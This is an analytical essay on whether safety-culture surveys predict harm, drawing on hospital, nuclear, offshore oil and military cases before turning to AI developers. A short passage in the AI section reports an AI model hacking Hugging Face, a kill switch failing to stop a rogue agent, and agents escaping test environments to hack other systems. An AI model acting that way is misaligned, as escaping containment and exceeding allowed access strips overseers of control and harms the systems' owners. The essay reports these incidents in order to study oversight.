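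For the hospital survey by Sorra and Dyer, the only outcomes were the staff's own safety grade for their unit and the number of events they said they had reported. The other three questionnaires had no outcomes. Alsalem and colleagues judged only the papers that introduced the questionnaires, and later work has filled some of the gaps. *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2008) cites studies linking high scores on that questionnaire, one of the five, to fewer medication errors, fewer bloodstream infections and shorter stays in intensive care. Infections are the most persuasive outcome, because a laboratory can detect one whether or not staff feel able to admit mistakes.

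Deilkås and Hofoss's test shows how hard it is to collect such evidence inside one hospital. They had 1,306 completed questionnaires from 47 units, with alphas between 0.68 and 0.85, but records of harm to patients for only six departments and patient satisfaction ratings for only four. They acknowledged that so few departments could not support a positive conclusion, but thought a lack of correlation could be a sign of low validity. Even that is doubtful, because with six departments a test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than nine times out of ten.

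Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two departments in another Norwegian hospital trust and found more harm in the one with the better culture score. He gave staff a Norwegian version of Sorra and Dyer's survey and had a trained team search 272 patient records for signs of harm. The department that averaged 3.90 out of 5 for the culture of its units had harm in 20 per cent of its records, compared with 7 per cent in the department that averaged 3.62. Staff in the higher-scoring department also thought their patients were safer and said they had reported fewer events.

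Farup concluded that hospitals should not treat survey scores as a substitute for evidence of patient safety until researchers have tested them better against harm. That is good advice, but this study is weak support for it because it covers 272 patients but compares only two departments. Even if culture scores and harm correlated at −0.39 across all departments, as strongly as in any of the meta-analyses, the department with the better score would have more harm in about 37 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. The figure would be somewhat lower for a pair chosen because their scores differed, as these were.

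The extra harm was also nearly all minor. The better-scoring department had 21 records with temporary harm that needed treatment, and the other had 5. More serious harm appeared in 7 and 5 records respectively, including three deaths in each department. Farup suggests that the better-scoring department may simply have written down more of its minor events, which a good safety culture would encourage. Another suggestion is that its staff lacked the expertise to notice their own failings. The records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the method of searching them is unreliable. In earlier studies, when two teams used it on the same records, only 31 per cent of the events were found by both.

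Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin of safety climate and staff accidents in hospital work groups. Groups that worked more safely had fewer accidents the following year, but groups with a better safety climate did not. With 33 groups, the study would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.24. Overall, the hospital evidence is compatible with a modest link between survey scores and harm, and with no link for some questionnaires.

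### Whether the tests pick out the better surveys

The pooled studies can't show whether a survey has to pass the usual tests to predict accidents, because nearly all of the surveys had passed them. Christian and colleagues counted workers' average answers as a group's climate only if the workers agreed well enough, typically with an r_wg of at least 0.70. Researchers also seldom publish a scale with a poor alpha. The studies may show how well passing surveys predict accidents, but they include too few failing surveys for a comparison.

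The nine themes of the nuclear survey provide some evidence, since they varied in quality and Morrow and colleagues compared all of them with the same outcomes. The table shows each theme's alpha, its ICC(2) (the reliability of a site's average), and its average correlation with the eleven outcomes over both years.

| Theme | Alpha | ICC(2) | Average correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning attitude | 0.85 | 0.62 | −0.29 |
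| Management commitment | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Decision-making | 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| Safety communication | 0.87 | 0.65 | −0.24 |
| Supervisor responsibility | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 0.90 | 0.51 | −0.21 |
| Prioritising safety | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Training quality | 0.78 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Personal responsibility | 0.77 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Themes with better statistics predicted outcomes better. Across the nine themes, the strength of a theme's link with outcomes correlated at about 0.72 with its alpha and 0.81 with its ICC(2). Much of this comes from one theme, personal responsibility, which did poorly on every measure. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.55 and 0.61, and neither is significant with eight themes.

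Every theme exceeds the usual alpha threshold of 0.70, including the one that predicted almost nothing, so that threshold would not have helped identify the more predictive themes. A minimum ICC(2) of 0.60 would have done better. The five themes above it had an average correlation of −0.25 with the outcomes, compared with −0.18 for the four below it. Part of the difference arises because a site average that is mostly noise cannot correlate strongly with anything. ICC(2) is still useful because it can identify a noisy average before anyone has outcome data.

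Christian and colleagues' averages show the same pattern. Among their seven themes for individual workers, management commitment had the highest reliability (0.89) and the strongest correlation with accidents (−0.21). Work pressure had the lowest reliability (0.76) and the weakest correlation (0.07, positive because pressure is bad for safety). But the themes cover different subjects, so management commitment may predict accidents better because managers matter more, rather than because it was measured more reliably.

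The best evidence on expert judgement is a test by Beus and colleagues. They removed the names from 29 climate questionnaires and gave them to four raters, two professors of organisational psychology and two doctoral students. The raters judged how many items were unrelated to safety climate and how much of the subject was missing. The researchers then checked whether these ratings explained why some questionnaires were more strongly linked to injuries than others.

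For injuries after the survey, the experts' ratings explained 5 per cent of the differences among ten results. Random ratings would have explained about 22 per cent on average, so there is no sign that the experts could tell which questionnaires would predict injuries. But the questionnaires in this group may have been too similar for a fair test. On average, only 4 per cent of their items were off the subject, and Beus and colleagues think more variety would have revealed an effect.

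The questionnaires varied more in the studies of past injuries, where the ratings explained 79 per cent of the differences among nine results. Questionnaires with gaps in their coverage had weaker links with injuries, which supports having experts check for missing content. But questionnaires with more off-topic items had stronger links. The most common off-topic items were about how dangerous the job was, and people in dangerous jobs get hurt more often. If experts had removed these items, the questionnaires would have measured safety climate better but been less closely linked to past injuries.

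Changes to a survey that experts approve of can therefore weaken its correlation with accidents. Removing off-topic items still makes sense, because a company can learn how dangerous its jobs are by examining them and needs the survey to measure its safety culture.

### From industries with accidents to industries without

Christian and colleagues' studies come from many settings, including factories, hospitals, building sites, oil platforms, mines and an army. Given that range, we can reasonably expect a standard safety survey in an unstudied industry to correlate with everyday injuries, perhaps at about −0.2. This expectation is based on the record of such surveys in general, so it would be mostly justified for a new survey even before its maker had calculated any alphas.

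How much a pass should raise confidence that a survey predicts harm depends on how often useless surveys also pass. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all new surveys predict harm, and that 95 per cent of those pass the usual tests, as do 85 per cent of the useless ones. A survey that passes then has a 53 per cent chance of predicting harm, up from 50 per cent, while one that fails has a 25 per cent chance. A pass changes the chance less than a fail does whenever most surveys pass, as they seem to. To make a pass more informative, survey makers would have to use tests that useless surveys often fail, such as a demanding minimum for ICC(2).

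A harder problem is that the pooled studies cover injuries, while buyers in industries without accident data usually worry about disasters. Beus and colleagues found two small studies that counted only more serious later injuries. The average correlation in those was −0.08, compared with −0.26 where researchers had included minor injuries. With so few groups, the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to extend the result from injuries to disasters.

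The nuclear study is more relevant, since an unplanned shutdown at least involves the reactor. But even if scores predict shutdowns, and shutdowns are correlated with the risk of a serious accident, scores may not predict serious accidents. Suppose scores correlate at −0.27 with shutdowns, and shutdowns at 0.5 with the true risk of a serious accident. The correlation between scores and that risk could then be anything from −0.97 to +0.70. If scores were related to the risk only through shutdowns, it would be about −0.14.

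Engineers can narrow that range if they know how serious accidents begin. For instance, if most would start with the same equipment faults and hurried decisions that cause shutdowns, a survey that predicts shutdowns probably also provides some information about serious accidents. In an industry where nobody yet knows how the worst accidents would start, the range stays wide.

### A study that would settle it

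The industry institute that owns the American nuclear data could run a useful first test without surveying anyone. Morrow and colleagues cut 50 of the survey's original 110 items, many of them on the usual statistical grounds. The institute still has the outcome records for the 63 sites, so a researcher could check whether the rejected items predicted shutdowns, errors and water impurities less well than the 60 that were kept. The comparison would have to exclude items dropped only because they repeated another item. If the rejected items predicted these outcomes just as well, the statistics that survey makers use to choose items would not help them find the ones that predict.

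A full answer needs more sites and more varied questionnaires. Around 200 warehouses or building sites would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, provided they do similar work and an insurer or another outsider counts their injuries. Experts would rate a pool of several hundred items in advance. Each worker would answer a random selection, much as staff did in the FAA's 2023 survey, to keep the survey short.

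The researchers could then assemble hundreds of different questionnaires from the same pool and calculate the expert ratings, alpha and ICC(2) for each. After a year, they would compare each questionnaire's scores with the injuries that followed, adjusting for each site's earlier injury record. They would also need to set aside some sites to check the result, since a few of the hundreds of questionnaires would predict well by luck. The pool should include plenty of items that experts had rejected, because the researchers could not tell whether the tests make any difference if they studied only good questionnaires.

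## Can troubled organisations produce good scores?

A survey that predicts accidents on average can still give high scores to some badly run organisations. The more often this happens, the less a high score should reassure a regulator. Suppose one organisation in ten is badly run, and 90 per cent of the well-run ones score high. If 40 per cent of the badly run ones also score high, a high score lowers the chance that an organisation is badly run from 10 per cent to about 5. If 80 per cent of them do, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent, and the regulator has learned almost nothing.

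Nobody seems to have measured that percentage for a safety-culture survey. Researchers have instead studied a few organisations that happened to survey their staff before something went wrong. The best known is Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform.

### The blowout on Snorre A

*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes how staff on Snorre A, a floating platform in the North Sea, passed from Saga Petroleum to Norsk Hydro to Statoil within four years. Each time, they had to learn new procedures and get to know new colleagues, and many just wanted to be left alone. Statoil took over on 1 January 2003, and a safety-culture survey of the platform's staff that year produced favourable results.

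In November 2004 Statoil wanted to reuse an old well with holes in its steel casing. A length of pipe inside the casing covered the holes, and a plug deep in the well kept out the gas below. The first plan was to leave the plug intact while the crew pulled out the pipe. On 2 November the planners agreed to perforate the plug first, so that the crew could pump concrete beneath it. The crew would then uncover the holes while the well was open to the gas reservoir, but the planners did not think that through. They postponed a meeting about the risks until 19 November. The drilling rig then became free two days early, work began on the 19th, and the meeting never took place.

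According to Statoil (2005), the crew pulled the pipe on 28 November and the suction drew gas into the well. The gas escaped through the damaged casing to the seabed and came up under the platform. Lindberg writes in *Blowout on Snorre A* that workers saw the sea "boiling", and that the gas in the air reached 60 per cent of the concentration at which a spark could ignite it. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board. The 35 who stayed needed power to pump heavy mud into the well, so they restarted the main generators, even though this might have ignited the gas. They stopped the flow the next morning, when their mud tanks were almost empty, and nobody died.

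After the Snorre A blowout, Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority listed 28 breaches of the rules. Statoil had not followed its own procedures, had assessed risks badly and had involved managers too little. The authority concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident. Statoil then commissioned a deeper analysis with a research unit linked to a Norwegian university. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports that the analysis found the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions. Safety-culture surveys include questions about whether organisations welcome such challenges.

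Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the 2003 survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey and the reports described very different organisations, and Antonsen trusted the investigators more. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) gives his reasons. Investigations are more thorough, and an organisation badly wants to know why it nearly had a disaster. Investigators also describe other people's behaviour, so they gain nothing by making it look better.

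Antonsen was probably right to trust the investigators, since nobody disputes that the risk meeting was cancelled. But the survey may be less wrong than it looks, because it took place on the platform, while 21 of the 28 breaches happened on land during planning. A worker offshore could honestly have given the crew good marks while knowing little about the planners. The crew did respond well in the emergency, and the authority praised the people who stayed.

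More than a year also passed between the survey and the blowout, so conditions may have worsened. The platform's chief safety delegate disagreed, saying that all three owners had driven Snorre A too hard. Investigators can be wrong about culture too. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that Norwegian investigators who blame a "poor HSE culture" (health, safety and environment) may stop looking for causes too early.

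### A Dutch helicopter squadron

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a chance to repeat Antonsen's comparison in 2013, when a Dutch air force helicopter hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Its squadron had taken a safety-culture survey weeks earlier. The survey had 28 items, each with five descriptions of a workplace in random order, and respondents picked the one most like their own. The descriptions corresponded to five levels of maturity, from "pathological" to "generative", but respondents could not see which level each description represented.

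The researchers took the most common answer to each item as the squadron's level, then assigned levels to the findings in the accident report. The squadron had scored as mature on balancing safety against the mission and on knowing when to break rules. The investigators named both areas as causes of the accident. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the survey had inversely predicted safety.

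The study's tables suggest a more favourable view of the survey. On the three items about balancing safety against the mission, 32, 42 and 54 per cent of respondents chose one of the bottom three levels. About one in six picked the description of people who would rather take safety risks than cancel a training mission. On another item, 39 per cent said that nothing changes after an accident, and the investigators noted that a helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. The researchers lost these warnings by keeping only the most common answer to each item.

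The scoring may be partly at fault on the rule-breaking items. The survey's makers assigned the highest level of maturity to squadrons that trust their crews to recognise when a rule should not apply, and 63 per cent of respondents said that this described theirs. The crew then deviated from procedures several times before hitting the post. The respondents may have described their squadron accurately, and the survey's makers may have been wrong to treat that freedom as a strength.

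### Deepwater Horizon and Texas City

The explosion of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). About a month earlier, a team from Lloyd's Register had spent several days on board surveying the crew and holding focus groups. The rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned the work. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that the company wanted to understand its safety culture.

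According to *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), crew members "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", and many feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. But Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the same report as finding that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control. Transocean's summary described safety management on the rig as "relatively strong".

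A worker might readily report a faulty pump and still hide his own mistake, as staff at the Norwegian railway did. He would agree with a general statement about raising concerns, and a company that published only that result would look healthy. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* describes a similar mixture on four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009, where British inspectors praised training and communication but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Deepwater Horizon is a poor example of a good score before a disaster, because the survey team collected warnings that the company's summary played down.

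Two months before the March 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, the consultancy Telos gave the refinery's managers a report, based on a survey and interviews, in which workers described a strong fear of a catastrophic accident. An independent panel that BP set up after the explosions surveyed all five of the company's American refineries. Managers and office staff generally rated their refinery's process safety culture higher than operators and maintenance technicians did, so a site-wide average would have hidden the views of the people nearest the hazard.

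The panel also interviewed staff and concluded that three of the five refineries, including Texas City, lacked an open and trusting relationship between managers and workers. The other two of those three had not had a disaster on the scale of the Texas City explosion, so poor answers are evidently not a sure sign of one. The answers at Texas City may also have been partly a reaction to the recent explosion.

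### Gullfaks C

Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority surveyed 231 platform managers, technical staff and worker representatives in the country's offshore industry. According to NewsInEnglish.no's *Survey reveals offshore risk*, a quarter said they seldom or never used experience from earlier risk analyses when assessing new risks, and one in ten said jobs had started without the measures meant to reduce their risks.

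In May 2010 Statoil evacuated its Gullfaks C platform. Meland, in *Code red*, calls this the third critical situation in the same well within five months. According to NewsInEnglish.no, the safety authority concluded that "only chance" had prevented an underground blowout or an explosion. Meland also reports that a union leader cited research in which many Statoil employees felt that production and cost targets took priority over safety.

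This survey is not a clear success to set against Snorre A, because its respondents worked for at least eight companies and nothing in the published results singled out Gullfaks C. Some of the same admissions presumably came from platforms that had no such incident. The survey does show that people in responsible positions will sometimes report bad practice. It probably helped that the authority asked about specific things people had done, such as reusing old risk analyses, as well as whether safety came first.

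### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Researchers noticed Snorre A and the helicopter squadron because each had an accident. They did not look at the organisations that scored well and stayed safe, or at those that scored badly. Suppose 1,000 similar organisations take a survey, with 800 scoring well and 200 badly, and 16 of the 1,000 later have a serious accident.

| | Good score | Poor score |
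|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 800 | 200 |
| Accidents if poor scorers run four times the risk | 8 | 8 |
| Accidents if the score means nothing | about 13 | about 3 |

In the middle row the survey is very useful, yet half of the accidents happen at organisations with good scores. A critic could collect eight such cases from that row and 13 from the bottom row, but nobody could tell from the cases alone which row they came from.

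Estimating a survey's error rate requires data on every organisation surveyed, including those that have no accidents. The simplest way is to give many organisations the same survey, file the scores before any accidents happen, and then record accidents at all of them. Where accidents are too rare for this, regulators could send inspectors who have not seen the scores to a random sample of high scorers. If the inspectors examined 30 and found none badly run, the true share of badly run organisations among high scorers could still plausibly be as high as 10 per cent, by the rule of three, which is a loose limit but better than any available now.

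The inspectors would also have to examine poor scorers just as thoroughly, because an investigation as detailed as the one on Snorre A would probably find a few missed meetings and ignored procedures almost anywhere.

Researchers could also test old surveys. For each accident at an organisation with a survey on file, they could find several similar organisations that took the survey at about the same time and had no accident. Reviewers would read all the results without knowing which organisation was which, and try to pick out the one that had the accident. If they did no better than chance over several dozen accidents, the surveys would be of little use as warnings.

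### How good scores arise without good practice

Some respondents answer favourably because they want to please, or to think well of their own team. Surveys usually ask people to describe their workplace and their own conduct in it, and Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suspect that their respondents saw both too favourably. Cronbach's alpha cannot reveal this if everyone inflates their answers equally.

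Others fear that managers will recognise their answers, which is reasonable in a small unit. The helicopter squadron had 76 members, of whom 31 responded. A few facts about rank and job could have identified some of them, so the researchers published nothing else about the respondents. People who fear punishment for admitting a mistake take the greatest risk by answering honestly, so openness scores may be least trustworthy in the organisations that are least open.

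Unhappy staff may not answer the survey. Suppose 30 per cent of a workforce distrust management and only 40 per cent of them respond, compared with 80 per cent of their colleagues. The overall response rate is 68 per cent, which would please most survey makers, but distrustful people make up only 18 per cent of respondents. Some people may not respond because they doubt that managers will act on the results, which was the weakest point in the FAA's survey of its own staff. The most disillusioned people may have resigned before the survey, in which case the response rate does not include them.

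People with low expectations can honestly give a troubled organisation good scores. Someone who has only ever worked on a badly run platform may think it normal. In the helicopter survey, 91 per cent of respondents chose descriptions in which accidents cannot be prevented, including 26 per cent who thought people could only accept them. People who believe this have little reason to give their squadron a lower score after an accident. The crew in the accident had also taxied on the same platform without trouble the week before, which the investigators thought had given them a false sense of safety.

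Managers can also raise a score without making anything safer. Jagtman, Koornneef and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological issues and pitfalls of short safety culture questionnaires*, compare this to strengthening the sound parts of a leaking bucket. Suppose a survey has ten items, eight averaging 4.0 out of 5 and two averaging 2.0, for an overall score of 3.6. If managers raise the eight good items to 4.5 and ignore the other two, the score rises to 4.0 and they can report an improvement, although the two weak areas are no better.

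### When pay, licences or publicity depend on the score

These pressures should grow when something valuable depends on the result. Direct evidence from safety-culture surveys is thin. The closest case is the Norwegian railway, whose authorisation depended on improving its safety culture. Its scores rose without much visible change in daily work. Rolfsen reports that managers put significant effort into improvements, but argues that these efforts suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to fix. There was no similar railway without this condition for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the threat to its authorisation.

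Publicity had a clearer effect on a different kind of survey. British universities use their results in the National Student Survey to attract applicants. In 2008 staff at Kingston University told psychology students to give favourable answers, warning that a poor ranking would make their degrees worth less to employers. A student recorded them, and the funding council threw out the department's results. The students stood to gain from a high score, as would the staff of a company whose contracts depended on its safety score.

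Publicity can put pressure on safety representatives too. After the Gullfaks C incident, some of Statoil's main representatives signed a letter of reassurance from management. The environmental group Bellona reports that they later demanded the company remove their signatures. An outsider who saw only the letter would have thought they were satisfied.

Money distorts accident records, as when American pipe workers hid injuries for a bonus. Bonuses for high survey scores would probably distort the scores too, especially since ticking "agree" is easier than working while injured. But nobody appears to have tested this by tying bonuses to scores at some randomly chosen sites and not at others, then comparing how far scores diverge from inspectors' findings in the two groups.

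ONR withholds identifiable results from its inspectors, which removes a reason for British nuclear sites to inflate their scores but also makes the scores useless for regulation.

### Remedies and how well they work

Companies can ask outsiders to run the survey. The Deepwater Horizon crew told the Lloyd's Register team that they feared reprisals, which suggests that some people will be frank with a visitor. This is weak evidence, because nobody ran an internal survey on the rig at the same time for comparison. Outsiders can also get an inaccurate picture, since it was a researcher, Trond Kongsvik, who wrote up the favourable results from Snorre A. An outside team also has a reason to please its client. It would help if the team published its own summary, so that readers did not have to rely on a more flattering one from the client.

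*Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?* (Perry, 2016) describes how the consultancy DNV GL assessed its own safety culture by combining a company-wide survey with accident data, interviews and a review of its management system. The National Academies recommend a similar mix to companies.

Minimum group sizes protect people from being identified only if the survey maker also stops readers from working out a smaller group's results by subtraction. Suppose a department of 12 averages 3.5 and a published subgroup of nine averages 4.0. The department's answers add up to 42 and the subgroup's to 36, so the other three people averaged 2.0. Extreme averages are a risk in groups of any size, because an average of 5 out of 5 reveals everybody's answer. Jagtman and colleagues printed any average above 4.6 for one company's directors as 4.6.

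Reporting results only for groups above a minimum size clearly makes individual answers harder to identify, but there is less evidence that it makes people more honest, since respondents have to know about the rule and believe in it. The rule also hides the results of small crews, which may be the ones most worth hearing about. An outside team could ask a small crew for an interview without telling managers its score.

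Survey makers should report what the result would be if non-respondents had answered very differently. In the helicopter survey, two respondents (about 6 per cent) said that they would not report safety issues for fear of the consequences. The true figure for the squadron was 3 per cent if none of the 45 non-respondents felt the same way, and 62 per cent if all of them did. It is probably much nearer 3 per cent, but the exact figure cannot be determined from the survey alone.

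Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues checked that their respondents had roughly the same mix of ranks and jobs as the squadron. This is worth doing, but it could miss a difference in response rates between frightened and contented people in the same job. It is better to contact a random sample of the people who did not respond, and to interview some who have left. In Jagtman and colleagues' survey of an international aviation group, response rates ranged from 37 to 78 per cent across countries. A low rate in one country is a good reason to send somebody there.

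The easiest remedy is to look at the spread of answers and the worst items instead of the average. Jagtman and colleagues flagged any statement that more than 25 per cent of employees did not agree with, a threshold they admit was arbitrary. A similar rule for the helicopter survey, counting everyone who chose one of the bottom three levels, flags all three items on balancing safety against the mission. It also flags about half of the 16 items with full published results, so the squadron's commander would still have had to work out which ones mattered.

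Free comments can help reveal problems that good scores hide. In the aviation survey, 907 people wrote 2,256 comments, which filled more than 130 printed pages. Sorting them by country, business unit and type of job showed, for example, that maintenance staff in one unit said they lacked the right tools for a particular aircraft. The researchers treated such comments as concerns to check in interviews, not as established faults. The comments help only if someone reads them, and a manager who receives only a two-page table of averages won't see them.

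## What the tools can tell us about AI developers

Public debate about AI developers (the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models) turned to safety culture in 2026, mostly without survey data. That autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his charge that OpenAI is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushes from one launch to the next. He wanted developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. According to the newsletter thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. According to People Matters,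 OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson had recent incidents in mind, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions two. An AI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and a "kill switch" later failed to stop a rogue agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. AI developers therefore have some outcomes to record, but the incidents are few, companies have only begun to disclose them, and none is the irreversible loss of control that Robinson thinks would do more harm than a reactor meltdown.

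A resignation essay gives one person's view. Robinson was well placed to judge, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", but neither could show how many colleagues agreed. The evidence about Anthropic is similarly limited. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) relied on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture while growing past 5,000 staff. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. An anonymous survey of all staff could show how common such complaints are. The results would matter especially because, according to Tom's Hardware, six large AI companies have promised the US president that they will "self-police".

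### What exists in place of a validated survey

A search of research papers found no published, validated survey of safety culture at AI developers. The search was narrow, so one may exist in a journal it did not cover, and developers may run private surveys.

The nearest published instrument is for organisations that use AI. Akben and Coyne (2026), in *Measuring AI Leadership*, built a set of 108 items on how leaders guide AI-enabled work, including whether they make it safe to question an AI system's output. They checked the items against written definitions, chose the best ones with data from 589 leaders, and tested the result on 601 others. They split the 601 into three groups of about 200, each of which answered a different part of the set, so these data can't be used to test whether the leadership qualities in one part are distinct from those in another. The outcomes they used to check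 the scores came from the same 601 leaders at the same time. A good score means that a firm's leaders manage its use of AI well, which has little to do with whether a developer should release a new model.

Another candidate is psychological safety, for which researchers have had a questionnaire since 1999. *Safety First* (2026), a study of how employees take up AI tools, used 11 items, including "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas." A researcher at an AI developer might agree with that statement and still be afraid to suggest postponing a launch.

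The European Union has gone furthest towards asking developers for a survey. Its AI law applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the accompanying code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply in other ways, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. In the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture". One of its seven examples of such a culture is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks". The surveys should also find that staff know the channels for raising concerns and understand the company's safety framework, which states how it will manage severe risks.

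This is an example, not a requirement, and a company could point to others on the list, such as active reporting channels. Measure 8.3 does not set the survey's wording, response rate or pass mark, or require anyone outside the company to run it. It also counts only a favourable finding as a sign of a healthy culture. A company that gets a bad result therefore creates evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not asking. A better sign would be that a company runs the survey and acts on the answers, whatever they are.

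Unlike most survey questions, those on two of the three topics can be checked without accident data. For example, a company can give staff who say they understand its safety framework a short quiz, with questions such as who has the power to stop a release. It can then mark the answers against the framework document. The results would show whether staff who agree with "I understand the framework" actually do.

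A developer can also earn credit for risk culture with a staff survey that isn't about culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer xAI 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because its framework was the only one to mention employee surveys. The passage the paper quotes is about asking staff to predict future developments in AI, such as gains in capability. Such forecasts may be useful, but they don't show whether staff would feel safe reporting a fault.

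### How the Future of Life Institute judges culture

The most detailed outside judgement of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven experts graded the companies. For one indicator, reporting culture, the evidence consists of whistleblowing cases, agreements that restrict what staff can say, signals from leaders, outside evidence of psychological safety, leaks, and departures linked to safety. The institute gives more weight to behaviour than to written policy, and counts events from the past two years double.

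Looking at behaviour can reveal problems that a written policy does not show. Meta scored 4.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, not far behind Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6) and OpenAI (5.4). According to the index, however, Meta had actively enforced an agreement against disparaging the company, which undermines the policy. Assessors can also score written commitments very differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75 per cent for its speak-up culture, based on a few sentences promising anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The institute compared what it knew of xAI's policy with 29 features of good practice and gave xAI 1.0 out of 10.

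The index still gives readers no usable score for culture. Reviewers graded whole domains, and reporting culture is one of four indicators in the governance domain, along with matters such as a company's legal structure. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give it, so Anthropic's B for governance could reflect a good culture or a good company charter. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades and kept each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed, which was also true of the FAA's survey. The seven reviewers are AI researchers and governance specialists, and their published biographies mention no work on safety culture in other industries. The institute acknowledges that relying on practices it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture.

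The index treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, on the theory that companies with a healthy culture settle problems internally. But a company whose staff were too frightened to talk to journalists would also have few leaks.

The institute would like at least 70 per cent of staff to agree in a survey that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The question is sensible, but the benchmark is weak. At a company of 5,000 people, 1,500 could fail to agree and the company would still pass. Under the 25 per cent threshold that Jagtman and colleagues used in aviation, the same result would have counted as a warning. If 200 of the 5,000 tested models for dangerous behaviour, all 200 could be afraid to speak, and agreement would still be 96 per cent if everyone else agreed. The benchmark also has no minimum response rate. If 60 per cent of staff answered and 70 per cent of those agreed,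 only 42 per cent of all staff would have said that they could speak without fear.

### The 82 per cent who stayed silent

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers told a marketing firm, Movchan Agency, that they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said it had happened more than once.

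The headline was about safety, but the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy". Someone who once said nothing about a colleague's exaggerated sales figure would count among the 82 per cent. The question as reported also sets no time limit, so staying silent once years ago counts the same as staying silent last week.

Nobody can judge the percentage without knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them. There is no public register of AI workers to sample at random, and people with a grievance may be keener to answer a poll about it. If half of all AI workers had ever stayed silent, and they were four and a half times as likely to take part as the others, the poll would show 82 per cent. The same respondents strongly favoured pausing AI development, with 72 per cent ready to support a memorandum on it. That could mean that many people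 in the industry are worried, or that worried people were more likely to take part.

The poll has not been validated, so its 82 per cent figure is not reliable evidence about developers as a whole, and the poll cannot distinguish one company from another. Unlike many validated surveys, though, it usefully covered something respondents had done instead of their general opinion. Its most useful result is the list of reasons for silence, because even a biased sample can show which fears a better survey should cover. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry came up in 42 per cent of answers, and fear of losing equity (shares that staff receive as part of their pay) in 40 per cent.

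### Rewriting a nuclear question

AI developers could save time by borrowing survey items from industries with decades of practice. The nuclear survey by Morrow and colleagues included the statement "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Adapted to a decision about releasing an AI model, it might become "At this company, safety takes priority over release dates", which changes only a few words but most of the meaning.

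Everyone at a nuclear power station understands safety in a fairly definite way, as keeping the reactor under control and the radioactive material contained. At an AI developer, "safety" might mean stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, preventing criminals from using a model to hack banks, or keeping the model itself from escaping human control. Two people in neighbouring teams could agree with the same survey statement about safety while thinking of two different dangers, and the company might delay a release to prevent one but not the other.

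A nuclear reactor produces electricity every day, so its workers see many small trade-offs between safety and output. An AI company releases a major model a few times a year, and a handful of executives make the decision. Most staff know only whether the release date slipped. Their answers to survey questions about these trade-offs would tend to express general trust in the executives. Guldenmund suspected that answers to many questions about managers reflect this kind of general trust.

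Holding back a model may not reduce risk the way shutting down a reactor does if the company keeps using the model internally. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it lets staff use a model widely. An employee could truthfully say that safety took priority over the release date even if thousands of colleagues had been using an unassessed model for weeks.

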